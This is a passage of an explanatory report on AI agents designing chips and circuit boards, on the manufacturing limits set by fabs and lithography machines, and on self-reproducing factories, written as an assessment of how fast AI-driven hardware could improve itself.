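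*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presents Verkor's next project, VerTQ, a circuit for a compression method called TurboQuant. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier text, and TurboQuant cuts the memory they need by a factor of 4.3. Verkor knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant, so this project better addresses the concern that the models copied an existing design.

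The request for VerTQ left most of the circuit's structure up to the agents. Over about 80 hours, they chose an architecture, built 5,129 arithmetic units, and arranged them so that few signals had to cross between the FPGA's separate pieces of silicon. They also found that their circuit for calculating exponentials was sometimes too inaccurate, and replaced its formula with a more accurate one.

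VerTQ reached its target of 125 megahertz in the FPGA layout, but the tests of its correctness ran in simulation. Verkor had too few servers for long tests, so the test that covered all 36 layers of a language model used a context of only 64 tokens. Verkor had also told the agents to leave error handling out of the design, though most commercial chips would need it.

Krishna and colleagues found that the agents sometimes aimed for an unrealistic clock speed, or proposed complicated changes to the RTL when changing a setting in the layout software would have been enough. The biggest bottleneck was human review, and the only remedy they found was for the designers to think through the main limits on power, performance and area before the agents started.

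In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set goals for the agents, suggested major changes to the processor, approved the work and decided when to stop. Physical tests cost more than simulations, so designers use them sparingly. The records for part of the project list 115 simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and only four runs on an actual board.

At least one small chip designed by AI agents has reached tape-out. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a fleet of AI agents and in five weeks sent a circuit to a community manufacturing run, in which many designers share the cost.

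### Redwood

In August 2026, the start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, a chip that runs AI models in robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote the specification. *Redwood* (2026), the company's paper, reports that an AI system then produced the RTL, the tests, mathematical proofs about the circuits and the software for running models in under two weeks, without human help. The two weeks apparently exclude the time the architects took to write the specification.

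Architect Labs says its tests covered more than 95% of each block. This measure includes how much of the RTL code ran during the tests and how many situations on a prepared list came up, but it does not give the probability that a block is correct. The same AI system wrote the design and the tests, so if it misread the specification, both could contain the same mistake.

Running the design on an FPGA is a useful further check. A smaller version, Redwood Nano, runs at 250 megahertz on an AMD FPGA and can handle Llama and Qwen language models with billions of parameters. Architect Labs says the first version it loaded had no bugs, though it can only know that it found none.

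The company also reports that it could change the specification and have a new, tested design on the FPGA within 48 hours, though some whole-chip runs took longer. This may be more useful than the two-week figure, because a team that can rebuild a design in two days can try many architectures before paying to manufacture one.

The comparison with NVIDIA is less certain. Architect Labs predicts that if Samsung made Redwood on its 8-nanometre process, the chip would have 1.75 times the throughput of a Jetson Orin Nano, NVIDIA's small robot computer, and use about 47% less power. The company estimates that this would give Redwood 3.4 times the performance per watt.

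Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, stresses that the Jetson's figures are measurements, while Redwood's are a projection from the FPGA. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Engineers can use an FPGA to count the clock cycles a calculation takes, but they still have to estimate a manufactured chip's clock speed and power use. The chip's throughput would also depend on the memory attached to it.

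NVIDIA's products will also have improved by the time anyone can buy a Redwood chip. The week of the announcement, NVIDIA said that its Jetson Orin Nano 2, due in the first half of 2027, would have twice the inference performance of the current Orin Nano Super. That would beat Redwood's projected throughput. Redwood might still be more efficient, since NVIDIA promises only a 40% cut in power for the same performance.

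### Did Redwood help to improve itself?

Architect Labs says that an AI model running on Redwood found ways to improve Redwood. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (2026), reports that the company's announcement credits the model with improvements to the chip's timing and kernels, and says that running the model cost almost nothing. The *Redwood* paper says that Qwen, running on Redwood, helped to design the next version, and calls this an early step toward recursive self-improvement. Ebrahim Hussain, one of the founders, told Business Insider that the work was at a very early stage, according to the 凤凰网 article.

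A language model gives much the same answers whichever chip it runs on, so Qwen could probably have suggested the same improvements on an NVIDIA chip. Redwood strengthens the loop only if it runs the model faster or more cheaply, letting the company examine more designs for the same money. Architect Labs could test this by giving two groups of agents the same budget, running one on Redwood and one on ordinary hardware, and comparing the chips they design. Without such a test, the claim shows that Redwood can take part in its own design, but not that it speeds up the work.

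The FPGA does, however, allow an unusually fast improvement loop. A better kernel is a software change and takes effect immediately. Better timing requires different circuits, but the company can load them into an FPGA within days, without waiting for a factory. In this narrow sense, hardware can already improve almost as quickly as software. But an FPGA generally needs much more silicon and power than a dedicated chip to do the same work, and loading new circuits doesn't change the FPGA itself.

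Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who developed AlphaChip at Google, left in 2025 to found Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to build a much larger loop. Jon Peddie Research's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* describes their plan, in which AI designs chips that train a better AI, which then designs still better chips. By January 2026, the company had raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion and had fewer than ten employees.

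The funding is evidence of investors' expectations, not of Ricursive's achievements. The best evidence for the plan is still AlphaChip, which predates the company and handles only one stage of chip design. To complete one round of the loop, Ricursive would need to design a chip with AI, have a factory make it, and use it to train a model that is better at designing chips. Redwood and Jalapeño are inference chips, so they would not meet that last requirement even in mass production.

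Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, an article from one of the company's investors, puts the average cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600–650 million, with human labour making up roughly 50–70% of that. Even if AI did all of that labour for free, about $180–325 million in other costs would remain.

### Frostbite

Human architects had decided Redwood's overall structure, but Architect Labs wanted the agents to decide it for its next processor. The company's *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a general-purpose processor with an entirely new instruction set.

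After searching research papers and comparing rough models, the agents chose a design based on interaction nets, an idea from 1990. In an ordinary program, one instruction may change a value that another needs, so the processor has to work out which instructions it can safely run together. An interaction net is a graph, and the processor computes by replacing pairs of nodes. Each value has only one owner and the replaceable pairs never overlap, so the processor can replace many pairs at once. For example, placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard takes 3,183 replacements. If the processor makes each replacement as soon as it can, it finishes in 262 steps, an average of about 12 replacements per step.

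The agents' first plan ran to 141 pages. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that many of the plan's numbers turned out to be physically impossible once the first RTL (the code that describes a chip's circuits) existed, and the team deleted the plan. Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested them on a fast software model of the chip. This produced a feature nobody had requested, which lets idle parts of the chip take work from busy neighbours and power down if there is none to take.

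People had chosen 25 test programs. The agents could use ten to tune the design, and Architect Labs kept the other 15 for the final test. It compared a cluster of four Frostbite tiles with a conventional processor core:

| Test programs | Frostbite's performance per watt, relative to the conventional core |
|---|---|
| The 10 used for tuning | 6.02 times |
| The 15 kept for the final test | 3.83 times |
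| All 25 (geometric mean) | 4.59 times |

Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, also notes the drop on programs without AI tuning. Some of the drop may come from differences between the two sets of programs, but 3.83 is the better guide to how Frostbite would do on a new program.

Even that figure may be too high for everyday computing. Architect Labs made some of the programs 64 times smaller than the standard versions, which probably suits a processor that keeps its data in small local memories. TechSpot likens the rival core, which Architect Labs won't name, to the small ones that phones use for background tasks. Nobody has manufactured Frostbite, so the power figures come from models. Existing x86 and Arm software won't run on it, and developers would have to write programs in a new language called Vine.

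Still, a gain of this size would be far larger than the improvements of up to 14% that OpenAI's models made in AMD's circuits. Changing the whole architecture gives agents more room to improve the chip than changing one block, though here it also means replacing the software.

Verkor and Architect Labs set their own tasks, so their results don't show whose agents are better. Researchers have begun to create shared tests, and *CHIA* (2026), a framework for research on AI-driven hardware design, cites two from 2026. ChipBench tests language models on chip design, and HSCO-Bench has agents design a system's hardware and software together. In *Architecture 2.0*, Janapa Reddi likens the situation to machine learning a decade ago, when claims were common but hard to compare. He credits the improvement since then to disciplined measurement, including shared test programs, rather than to a better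 model.

### JARVIS and its circuit board

Circuit boards are much quicker to make than chips, so researchers can automate the building and testing as well as the design. *JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory bench at the University of Georgia with a robot arm, a printer for conductive ink and solder paste, a machine that places components, and test instruments. A person asked for a notch filter, a circuit that removes one narrow band of frequencies. The AI agent decided that the filter should remove 60-hertz hum, a common interference from mains electricity, and set the numerical limits. It then designed the board and wrote the programs for the machines.

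Before using any material, the agent rehearsed the work in a simulation of the bench it had built from 3D scans. The rehearsal exposed five mistakes. One was in the test plan, which took no measurements between about 56 and 68 hertz and so missed the narrow band the filter is meant to remove. The test would have rejected a correct board, and the agent would then have redesigned the circuit unnecessarily.

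After a person approved the plan, JARVIS completed all 42 steps in 2 hours 39 minutes without help, while someone stood by the emergency stop. When the printer failed to recognise a tool, the agent had the arm remove it and put it back. Heating and cooling took 93 minutes, and the arm worked for only 33.

The board cut the 60-hertz signal by 50.6 decibels, to about 1/340 of its original strength, and passed five of its six checks. It failed the check at 1 hertz, where the signal should have passed almost unchanged but lost about 14% of its strength, twice the permitted amount. The agent concluded that the circuit was too sensitive to the electrical load on its output. Its new design, with a tenth of the resistance and ten times the capacitance, passed in simulation.

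JARVIS had designed, built and tested a board and learned from the result, but it had not shown that the lesson led to a better board, because Zhou, Hong and colleagues had not yet built the second one. It also did not improve its own machines. It suggested using forced air to cool boards faster, which would shorten later rounds but require changing the bench.

### The work that remains with people

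People chose the goal in all five projects, though the agents sometimes filled in a lot of detail. JARVIS, for example, turned a request for a filter into numerical limits.

People also decide how much risk to accept. Architecture 2.0's *What the Architect Owns* argues that human architects should demand stronger evidence as mistakes become more expensive, from the first comparison of possible designs to tape-out. Krishna and colleagues estimate that the masks, the patterned plates used to print a chip's circuits, cost more than $30 million for a 2-nanometre chip. Agents can look for bugs and estimate how many remain, but someone with authority over the money has to decide when the design is safe enough to manufacture.

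Analogue circuits are another gap. RTL describes digital circuits, which treat every signal as a one or a zero. Most processors also need analogue circuits, which work with continuously varying voltages, to generate the clock signal, regulate power and exchange data with memory at high speed. Their behaviour depends on the exact shape and surroundings of each transistor and wire, so engineers can't design them by writing RTL and letting a program choose standard cells. VerCore avoided part of the problem because, under its specification, the clock signal would come from outside, and an FPGA already has most of these circuits built in. JARVIS designed an analogue circuit, but it had only four resistors and four capacitors.

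A chip's layout must also follow rules specific to the factory that will make it. For advanced processes, factories usually share these rules only under confidentiality agreements, and their engineers may have to approve exceptions. Hsu's agent produced layouts that passed the rule checks for a 130-nanometre process from the manufacturer SkyWater, but that process is much older and its rules are public. Agents could use the same rule-checking software on a modern process if the factory gave them access.

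When the first chips come back from the factory, engineers run them at different voltages and temperatures and look for the causes of any faults. They may be able to fix a problem in software or sell the chip at a lower speed, but sometimes they have to pay for a new version. JARVIS suggests that robots and agents could take over some of the measurements. But finding a fault inside a chip is harder than testing a filter, because instruments can reach only a small fraction of the chip's signals. Neither Verkor nor Architect Labs had reached this stage with the designs they described.

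## Making the chips: factories, machines and delays

At tape-out, a chip is still a set of files. A fab, or chip factory, takes several months to turn those files into chips, and if the existing fabs are full, building another takes years. AI that designs a better chip in a week shortens neither delay, so both hardware loops depend on how much AI and machines can speed up manufacturing.

### From tape-out to a working accelerator

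The manufacturer first makes the masks. Light blurs features as small as those on a modern chip, so software has to distort the shapes on each mask until the blurred image matches the intended pattern.

The 30-centimetre-wide wafer then goes through the same cycle again and again. One machine deposits a thin film, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the coating. A developing fluid washes part of the coating away, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the coating no longer protects it. Other machines clean, polish and measure the wafer between these steps. A leading-edge chip needs roughly 80 masks, for the transistors at the bottom and the many levels of wiring above them.

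An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which other factories make by stacking memory chips and connecting them vertically. In packaging, other machines mount the processor and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. The finished part still has to go onto a circuit board, into a rack and into a data centre with enough power and cooling.

Manufacturers rarely publish how long all this takes. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, gave typical times in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (2021), and NVIDIA gave one for masks in 2023:

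| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Computing the pattern for one mask on ordinary processors | About 2 weeks |
| Processing a wafer, average chip | About 12 weeks |
| Processing a wafer, advanced chip | 14 to 20 weeks |
| Testing and packaging | About 6 weeks |

TSMC's accounts provide a rough check on whether these times still hold. The company had 87 days of inventory at the end of June 2026 and 82 days at the end of September. Much of that is presumably unfinished wafers, which fits with wafers taking three months or more to get through the factory. For a new chip, engineers also have to test the first samples and finish the software. OpenAI's Jalapeño took over a year to get from tape-out to its planned use in data centres.

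With 80 masks, 14 to 20 weeks comes to between 1.2 and 1.8 days per layer. The machines need only a fraction of that, and the wafer spends much of the rest waiting for one to become free. In the simplest model of a queue, if a machine is busy for a fraction u of the time, then:

average wait = u / (1 − u) × average processing time

When a machine is busy 80% of the time, a wafer waits four times as long as the machine takes to process it. At 95%, it waits 19 times as long. Real fabs do better because several identical machines share a queue and software plans the arrivals, but they face the same trade-off. Running the machines closer to their limit produces more chips but makes each one wait longer. A fab can rush one urgent batch past the others, but it can't do that for every batch.

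### Why output rises slowly

On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Wei was answering a question about a would-be competitor, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but TSMC's own projects fit that timeline.

For example, TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but in October it was still moving in and installing equipment. It expected volume production to begin in the third quarter of 2027, at least 15 months after the building was finished, and described this as slightly ahead of schedule.

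Even then, production starts small. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. It brought in 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. Engineers spend this period running many wafers to find the few steps that go wrong. If a wafer goes through 1,000 steps and each leaves a given chip unharmed 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips survive, compared with 90% if the rate per step is 99.99%.

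Even heavy spending expands chip supply slowly. TSMC spent $101 billion on buildings and equipment in the three years to 2025 and planned to spend $60–64 billion in 2026. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that, on its October call, the company still expected supply to be tighter in 2027. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. At 7%, it would double in about ten years, although most of the new capacity now goes to the advanced processes that AI chips use.

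The price of one fab is hard to isolate because companies announce spending for whole sites. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said an extra $100 billion for Arizona would pay for probably four or more plants, including some for packaging. That is an average of up to $25 billion per plant.

A better manufacturing process takes even longer, with Wei giving five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and reach high output. TSMC's next major process, A14, is due to enter volume production in 2028, roughly three years after N2. It should run 10–15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed, and fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. The power saving would allow about a third more computing per unit of electricity. Chip designers can add further gains, but software has recently become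 something like ten times as efficient every year.

Part of the reason is that each wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to pass through the factory. If engineers waited for each finished wafer before planning the next experiment, they could run only 13 to 18 experiments in five years. They save time by trying several variants at once and by running test wafers through only the few steps being studied. AI might choose more informative variants, but it would still have to wait for the wafers, however quickly it made decisions.

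Chipmakers have quicker ways to increase output. TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to 3-nanometre production, shifting work between processes and getting more wafers from its existing machines. These are largely planning and engineering problems, which AI could help with without any new buildings. Forethought expects anyone in a hurry to improve software first and, as those gains run out, to turn to chip designs that don't require refitting a factory. It also expects them to look for faster ways to build fabs.

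### The lithography machines

Every leading-edge fab depends on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest layers of its chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light that prints the coarser layers, so it can print finer lines in a single exposure.

That light is hard to produce. A laser hits about 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a plasma that glows in extreme ultraviolet. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, which leaves about 3% after ten reflections.

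ASML assembles each EUV machine but buys many of its more than 100,000 parts. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. ASML can't raise its output faster than such suppliers raise theirs, and few other companies could replace them. ASML's 2024 revenue from 44 EUV machines was €8.3 billion, or about €190 million each.

In July 2026, ASML (2026) announced its plans for the standard kind of EUV machine and for its most advanced DUV machines. If the second 30% increase applies to the larger 2027 figure, the plans come to:

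| Year | EUV machines | DUV immersion machines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 65 | About 130 | Capacity for the year |
| 2027 | About 85 | About 170 | Planned 30% increase |
| 2028 | About 110 | About 220 | Further 30% under study |

By October, ASML was saying that even this would not fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Euronews reports that the shortfall covers both 2027 and 2028 (*ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026). Some customers were already keen to secure machines for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

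Growth of 30% a year is fast for a factory and would double ASML's yearly output in about two years and eight months. Chipmakers can also print more wafers without adding machines. ASML sells upgrades for machines already in use, and a fab gains capacity if a process needs fewer exposures per wafer.

A newer type, high-NA EUV, prints finer lines because its optics collect light from a wider angle. TSMC plans to adopt it only in 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. *台积电法说会* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese report with a partial transcript of TSMC's October call, quotes him denying that adopting it later than competitors puts TSMC at a disadvantage. The largest chipmaker can therefore take years to find a better machine worth using.

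### What limited AI chip supply in 2026

Every accelerator needs a processor, memory, a package and a place to run, so the scarcest of these limits the number of working accelerators. When that shortage eases, a different one of the four soon becomes the limit.

Wafers from the most advanced processes were probably the main shortage. On TSMC's earnings call in April, an analyst said the company's customers all seemed to name wafers as their biggest constraint. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, didn't dispute this and said supply would remain very tight. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches the planned level, but it is building several more fabs for its 3-nanometre process.

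Packaging was almost as severe a constraint. In July, Wei told analysts that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. He even welcomed a competing packaging technology, saying that easing the shortage would help TSMC sell more wafers.

Memory was scarce too, judging by its price. TSMC reported that rising memory prices were hurting sales of cheaper phones and computers, and Wei joked that he envied a memory maker's gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 68%.

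Electricity and finance appear to have mattered less so far. TSMC sends staff to check on data centres because it doesn't want customers to pile up chips they can't use. According to 박, the company concluded in October that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for power and customers' finances. TSMC sells the wafers, so it isn't a neutral judge of demand, but it also stands to lose a lot if it builds fabs for demand that never comes.

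The 2026 shortage confirms that AI companies wanted more computing than the factories could supply, which gives some support to the argument about self-improving hardware. But the companies ordered that computing for commercial reasons, with people running the factories and investors paying for more of them. The shortage alone doesn't show whether software would stall without more chips.

### How automated fabs already are

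A modern fab has few workers on the floor. Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes of up to 25. Each machine loads the wafers, runs a stored recipe of temperatures, gases and times, and sends its measurements to a central system, which may adjust the recipe for the next batch. This saves labour and keeps out dust from people. These steps are already close to fully automated, but running a fab also involves other work.

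The rest of the work looks quite different:

| Work | Who or what mostly does it |
|---|---|
| Carrying wafers and running recipes | Machines |
| Deciding which batch goes next | Software, with staff for the exceptions |
| Routine measurements and small corrections | Software |
| Cleaning machines and replacing worn parts | Technicians |
| Finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault | Engineers, with software to search the data |
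| Installing and aligning new machines | Engineers from the supplier and the fab |
| Developing a new process | Engineers, with some help from algorithms |
| Putting up the building | Construction workers |

Lithography machines need continued work after they are delivered to a fab. In the second quarter of 2026, €2.8 billion of ASML's sales, or 30%, came from servicing and upgrading installed machines, though some of that paid for parts and software rather than labour.

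Installation takes even more people. ASML said in 2024 that a high-NA machine arrived in about 250 crates and took 250 engineers six months to install. In 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. That fab was to have the same ceiling vehicles and automatic recipes as any other, but they were no use until people had installed the machines.

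Much chipmaking knowledge also seems to stay with particular teams. TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest processes because, it says, starting production quickly requires close contact with its research staff there. If recipes alone were enough, TSMC could start just as quickly in Arizona by sending the files.

So chip production is already automated, but building new fabs is not. A fab with no operators would produce chips at much the same rate as today's fabs. To build a second fab without people, machines would have to do the tasks in the last five rows of the table. Several of these involve crawling into cramped spaces, handling delicate parts and diagnosing faults in machines that weren't designed for robots to repair.

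### What AI has improved inside the fab

The best-documented gain is in computing the mask patterns. NVIDIA moved this calculation from ordinary processors to its own AI chips. In March 2024 it reported that, in tests with TSMC, the calculation ran 45 times as fast for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times as fast for conventional ones. Most of that speedup comes from faster chips and better-organised arithmetic. Generative AI doubled the speed again by proposing a nearly correct mask for conventional software to refine.

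This is a real link in the chip loops, since NVIDIA's chips help make the masks for their successors. But cutting one mask's calculation from two weeks to a night saves at most two weeks in a process that lasts about half a year. The larger benefit may be that engineers have time to compute more complicated masks, which print more accurately.

Inspection and process control offer another route, because a fab with fewer defects gets more chips from the same wafers. In a simple model, if defects fall at random, the share of good chips is:

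share of good chips = e^(−A × D)

A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If large AI chips of 8 square centimetres had 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of them would work. Halving the defects would raise that to 67%, giving about 50% more working chips without a new factory. The gain shrinks as a process matures, and designers already reduce the losses by building in spare circuits. Fabs use image recognition to sort defects and statistical models to adjust their machines, but they guard their defect rates closely, so outsiders can rarely tell how much of an improvement is due to AI.

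Researchers have published more about scheduling. In *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025) trained programs to choose which batch a machine should process next and tested them in simulation. The programs cut delays by more than 10% on simplified public models of a fab, but by at most 4% on data from a real fab, where they also raised output by up to 1%. Real fabs are more complicated than the public models, and engineers have spent years tuning their existing rules. An extra 1% of output is worth a lot of money to a company like TSMC, but it is small compared with the shortage of 2026.

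### Experiments in which AI develops the process

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research ran a contest to develop a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Players tested their recipes on a simulator instead of a real machine, and each test cost them roughly what a real one would, in imaginary money. The player who met the target at the lowest total cost won.

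The best human player, a senior engineer, spent $105,000. The researchers then ran three optimisation algorithms 100 times each, starting with no knowledge of etching, and fewer than 5% of the runs beat the engineer. The algorithms wasted money on hopeless recipes at the start. The engineers knew roughly which recipes to try but struggled with the final adjustments, when changing one setting to fix a fault tended to create another. When an engineer did the early work and then handed over to an algorithm, the cost fell by about half.

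The experiment covered a single step in a simulator, and the algorithms were not language models. A current model has been trained on a lot of text about plasma etching and might well supply the rough guidance that the engineer gave, so the result is weak evidence that people must stay in charge of the early stage. Every test probably still takes time and money, and prior knowledge probably still helps most when few tests are possible.

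Materials research has gone further in removing people from the laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab in California. Software chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable and proposed recipes based on published papers. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and took X-ray measurements, and a trained model judged whether the product was the intended compound. When a recipe failed, the system proposed another. The researchers reported that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work.

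Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. In their view, the automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable, and about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. The robots did the physical work without trouble, but the system was poor at identifying what they had made. A loop that learns from such mistakes can go wrong faster than a person would.

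Neither experiment produced something a fab could use directly. A new material for chips also has to be extremely pure, survive hundreds of later steps and not contaminate expensive machines. Engineers can confirm that only by running wafers.

### Terafab and other plans

Several companies have announced plans to use more AI in chip factories. In October 2025, for example, Samsung and NVIDIA announced that Samsung would use more than 50,000 NVIDIA chips to bring AI into its design and manufacturing. The plan adds computing to factories that people built and still maintain.

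The most ambitious plan is Terafab, a joint project of Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. *Elon Musk's Vision* (Kachru, 2026) reports that the factory, in Grimes County, Texas, is to make chips for Tesla's robots and for data centres in orbit. Musk would own the chip factory, a robot maker and an AI developer, which is closer to a full hardware loop under one owner than anything else announced so far. But the companies promise thousands of jobs, so they evidently don't expect robots to do all the work.

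Musk's planned Terafab chip factory would have 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, or about 9 square kilometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026) reports that Musk has said it will be the largest building in the world. The initial investment of $16.8 billion is just over a quarter of what TSMC planned to spend in 2026, so the finished project would need far more money.

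At the end of September 2026, Terafab was a building site. Photographs showed concrete foundations, steel reinforcement for the next sections and land that crews were still clearing (Jin, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, 2026). In October, Musk gave the third quarter of 2028 as the target for volume production, but he put "big error bars" on the date and called the schedule very aggressive (Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026). By Wei's rule that a fab takes three to five years to build and ramp up, one begun in the summer of 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

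Terafab eventually aims to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power. One of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips is rated at 1,200 watts and contains two large pieces of silicon, so a terawatt would take roughly 1.7 billion such pieces. If each wafer holds 60 pieces and none are defective, that is about 28 million wafers a year. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and a machine handles 100 wafers an hour without ever stopping, Terafab would need more than 600 EUV machines. ASML's plans for 2026 to 2028 total about 260 machines for the whole world. Even if the machines ran twice as fast, Terafab would need more than 300, not counting those needed to make memory chips.

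Better chips could change the figures, and ASML could expand further. But even if Musk owned the fab, he would still depend on ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf, and he may still depend on TSMC. Wei said in October that the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use some of Terafab's capacity. He said different arrangements were possible, but TSMC would have to operate the plant.

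## Robots that build robots and factories

To grow without outside suppliers such as ASML, a system of machines would have to make every kind of part and machine it contains. Mathematicians and engineers worked on this problem decades before anyone sold a humanoid robot.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Experience with machine tools suggests that it couldn't, since a lathe is more complicated than the parts it cuts. But living things reproduce, and over many generations some of their descendants have become more complicated.

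Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as rigid rods, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld or cut connections. The machine has a constructor, a copier, a control unit and a stored description of all three. The constructor can build any machine from its description, which it uses up in the process. The copier turns one description into two, and the control unit determines when the other two act.

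To reproduce, the machine first makes two copies of its description. Its constructor follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and control unit. Its control unit then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. If the copier makes three copies instead, the original machine keeps one and can reproduce again.

The machine both follows the description as instructions and copies it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that this avoids an infinite regress in which the description would have to contain a description of itself.

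The design also lets machines change from one generation to the next. If the description includes an extra device, an error in that part gives the next machine a different device, which all later generations inherit. An error in the description of the constructor, copier or control unit usually leaves the next machine unable to reproduce. Von Neumann was thinking of random mutations, but an engineer or an AI could change the description on purpose, and one good change would improve every later machine.

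Von Neumann admitted that taking the parts for granted threw half the problem "out the window", perhaps the more important half. He also put off the question of fuel and energy, and the machine could not repair itself. Real robots would have to make their rods and muscles from ore and find the energy to do it.

### NASA's lunar factory

A NASA summer study in 1980 addressed the half of the problem that von Neumann had left out. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and copy itself using lunar soil. Mining robots would dig up the soil, and a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut the parts, and assembly robots would put them together. A roof of solar cells would power the factory.

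The team assumed, as a trial value, that the factory would copy itself in one year, then estimated the machinery it would need. The estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tons, so 100 tons seemed plausible. They included 22 tons for the solar roof and 12 tons for robots that melt soil into paving slabs, but only 3 tons for making electronics. Electronics were much simpler in 1980, and 3 tons would not cover the machines in a modern chip factory.

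If each factory worked only on its own copy, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. If all of them worked together on each new factory, there would be more than 12,000, because each one would start contributing sooner. The team allowed two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night.

### Closure and the last few parts

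Copying a production system takes parts and work, and closure is the share of these that the system itself supplies. The NASA team asked whether the factory could make all its parts (closure of matter), power the work (closure of energy) and control it (closure of information). The factory has to be able to make every kind of part, and to make enough of each, fast enough.

Filling one gap can open others. A factory that can't make bearings needs a grinding machine, which may contain parts that the factory can't make either. Let m be the average number of new kinds of part that the factory has to add for each kind it already has. If m is below 1, each original kind leads to a total of:

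1 + m + m² + m³ + ... = 1/(1 − m)

That comes to 2 kinds if m is 0.5 and 10 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. We know the list can end, at least with people's help, because machines in the world economy make all the machines it uses. But Freitas and Zachary (1981) point out that nobody knows how small such an economy could be.

The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every element it needed, for three different mixes of materials:

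| Mix of materials | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram of product |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average American use of non-fuel materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| American industry as a whole | 84 | 2,984 kg |

For all three, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for 90% closure. Most of the work goes into extracting small amounts of rare elements. The team therefore suggested it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10% from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

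Weight is a sensible measure for a lunar factory, because launching anything from Earth is expensive. It is a poor measure for a factory on Earth, where sending a chip across the world costs little and making it is the hard part. Suppose a robot weighs 35 kilograms and its makers have to buy 700 grams of chips, bearings and magnets. Their closure is 98% by weight, but without the other 2% they can't finish a single robot. If a robot needs several kinds of part, the number that can be built is:

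robots per year = the smallest value of (yearly supply of a part ÷ number of that part in each robot)

When one essential part is scarce, a surplus of the others doesn't increase the number of robots that can be built. For example, doubling the supply of aluminium frames adds no robots if there aren't enough magnets for the motors.

### How fast robots could multiply

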